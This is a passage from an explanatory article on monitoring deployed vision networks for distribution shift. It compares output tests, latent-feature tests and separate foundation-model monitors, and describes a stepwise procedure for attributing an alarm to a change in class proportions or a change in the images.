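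One of the self-supervised networks was trained only on ImageNet photographs, yet it sometimes beat the one trained on medical images of the same kind. A hospital could therefore use a single ready-made network to monitor several diagnostic systems. But the study counted every shift as one to detect, so it does not show whether the extra alarms would be useful.

Roschewitz and colleagues got the best overall results by combining the output tests with a self-supervised network. With 1,000 images, the combination detected more than 80% of nearly every kind of shift. They then used both sources to work out what had changed:

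1. Test the outputs for each class and the separate network's features, with a Bonferroni correction over all the tests.
2. After an alarm, estimate the new class proportions from the outputs.
3. Resample the reference data to match those proportions.
4. Test the features again. If the difference has disappeared, attribute the alarm to the new class proportions. If it remains, the images themselves have changed.
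5. If the images have changed, test the outputs again. If their difference has disappeared after the resampling, conclude that the class proportions have changed as well.

With 1,000 images, the procedure identified 95% of pure changes in class proportions and 85% of mixed shifts. It also helps with the earlier example, in which fog and a change in class proportions had the same effect on the predicted classes. Matching the proportions would not make the foggy images resemble the clear ones, so the feature test should still find a difference. The estimate in step 2 is less reliable with fog, because it assumes that images within each class have not changed.

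### Access, cost and retraining

Schotschneider and colleagues conclude from their survey that no single monitor position covers every risk. They consider input monitors suited to obvious anomalies but weak on subtle ones, internal monitors informative but often resource-intensive, and output monitors simple but vulnerable to confident errors. They give internal monitors the highest rating for addressing OOD inputs, adversarial attacks and errors on familiar inputs. But the ratings are based on separate publications that didn't test the monitors on the same data.

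Monitoring a network's internal features does not always require much extra computation. The network has to compute its features anyway, and DriftLens tests them in a fraction of a second. A monitor built on a foundation model has to run a second network on every input, and that network may be larger than the one being monitored.

| | Network's outputs | Network's latent features | Separate general-purpose model | Classifier trained on old and new inputs |
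|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | predictions | internal activations | inputs | inputs, including many new ones |
| Main cost | very small | storing and comparing features | running a second network | training for each comparison |
| Use with other networks | needs a new reference | needs a new reference | possible if they learned from similar data | possible if they learned from similar data |
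| After retraining on the same data | rebuild | rebuild | keep | keep |
| After retraining on new data | rebuild | rebuild | update the reference | update the reference |

The choice often depends on whether the network's internal features are accessible. Keser and colleagues point out that a carmaker may buy a perception network whose supplier keeps its design secret. Internal access may be most valuable for object detectors, because their outputs may contain no trace of an object they missed. According to *TRIM* (2026), early layers are more informative than final-layer features for detectors that use LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances. The early layers' higher resolution suits the sparse points that the sensor produces.

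A separate model is easier to maintain, but it still depends on the training data of the network it monitors. Keser and colleagues fitted their monitor to the same Cityscapes images used to train the segmentation network. If engineers later add foggy images and the network learns to handle them, the old monitor will keep flagging fog until they add foggy images to its reference data too, although they can keep the feature extractor. Two networks that share a camera but were trained on different images also need different reference data.

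### Which monitor suits which system

Output monitoring is the sensible minimum for a classifier. It needs almost no extra computation and is the best of the tested options for detecting changes in class proportions. It may also be the only option for a customer who receives predictions from a supplier but cannot store or analyse the original inputs, perhaps for privacy reasons.

The network's latent features are a better choice than the inputs alone when harmless changes are common and false alarms are a serious problem. The invoice experiment gives only weak support for this choice. The network should also rarely be updated, because each update requires a new reference.

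A separate general-purpose model is the better choice when the supplier keeps the network closed, when engineers retrain it often, or when unfamiliar objects and new equipment are the main concern. It is also useful when several networks use the same images, since one set of features can work for all of them. Training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones is too slow for a car that must react within seconds, but it suits a hospital that reviews thousands of unlabelled scans every few months.

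For a system where missed shifts are dangerous, the medical results favour testing both the outputs and a separate model. Each test then has less power, because the significance level is split between them. In the earlier example of top-class probabilities falling from 0.90 to 0.86, halving the significance level lowers the power of the test on a 100-image window from 85% to 76%.

The two tests will sometimes disagree. If only the separate model raises an alarm, the change may be harmless, or the guarded network may be failing to detect something important and making confident errors. The engineer should have a random sample of the new inputs labelled to find out which. If only the outputs raise an alarm, the engineer should first check for a change in class proportions.
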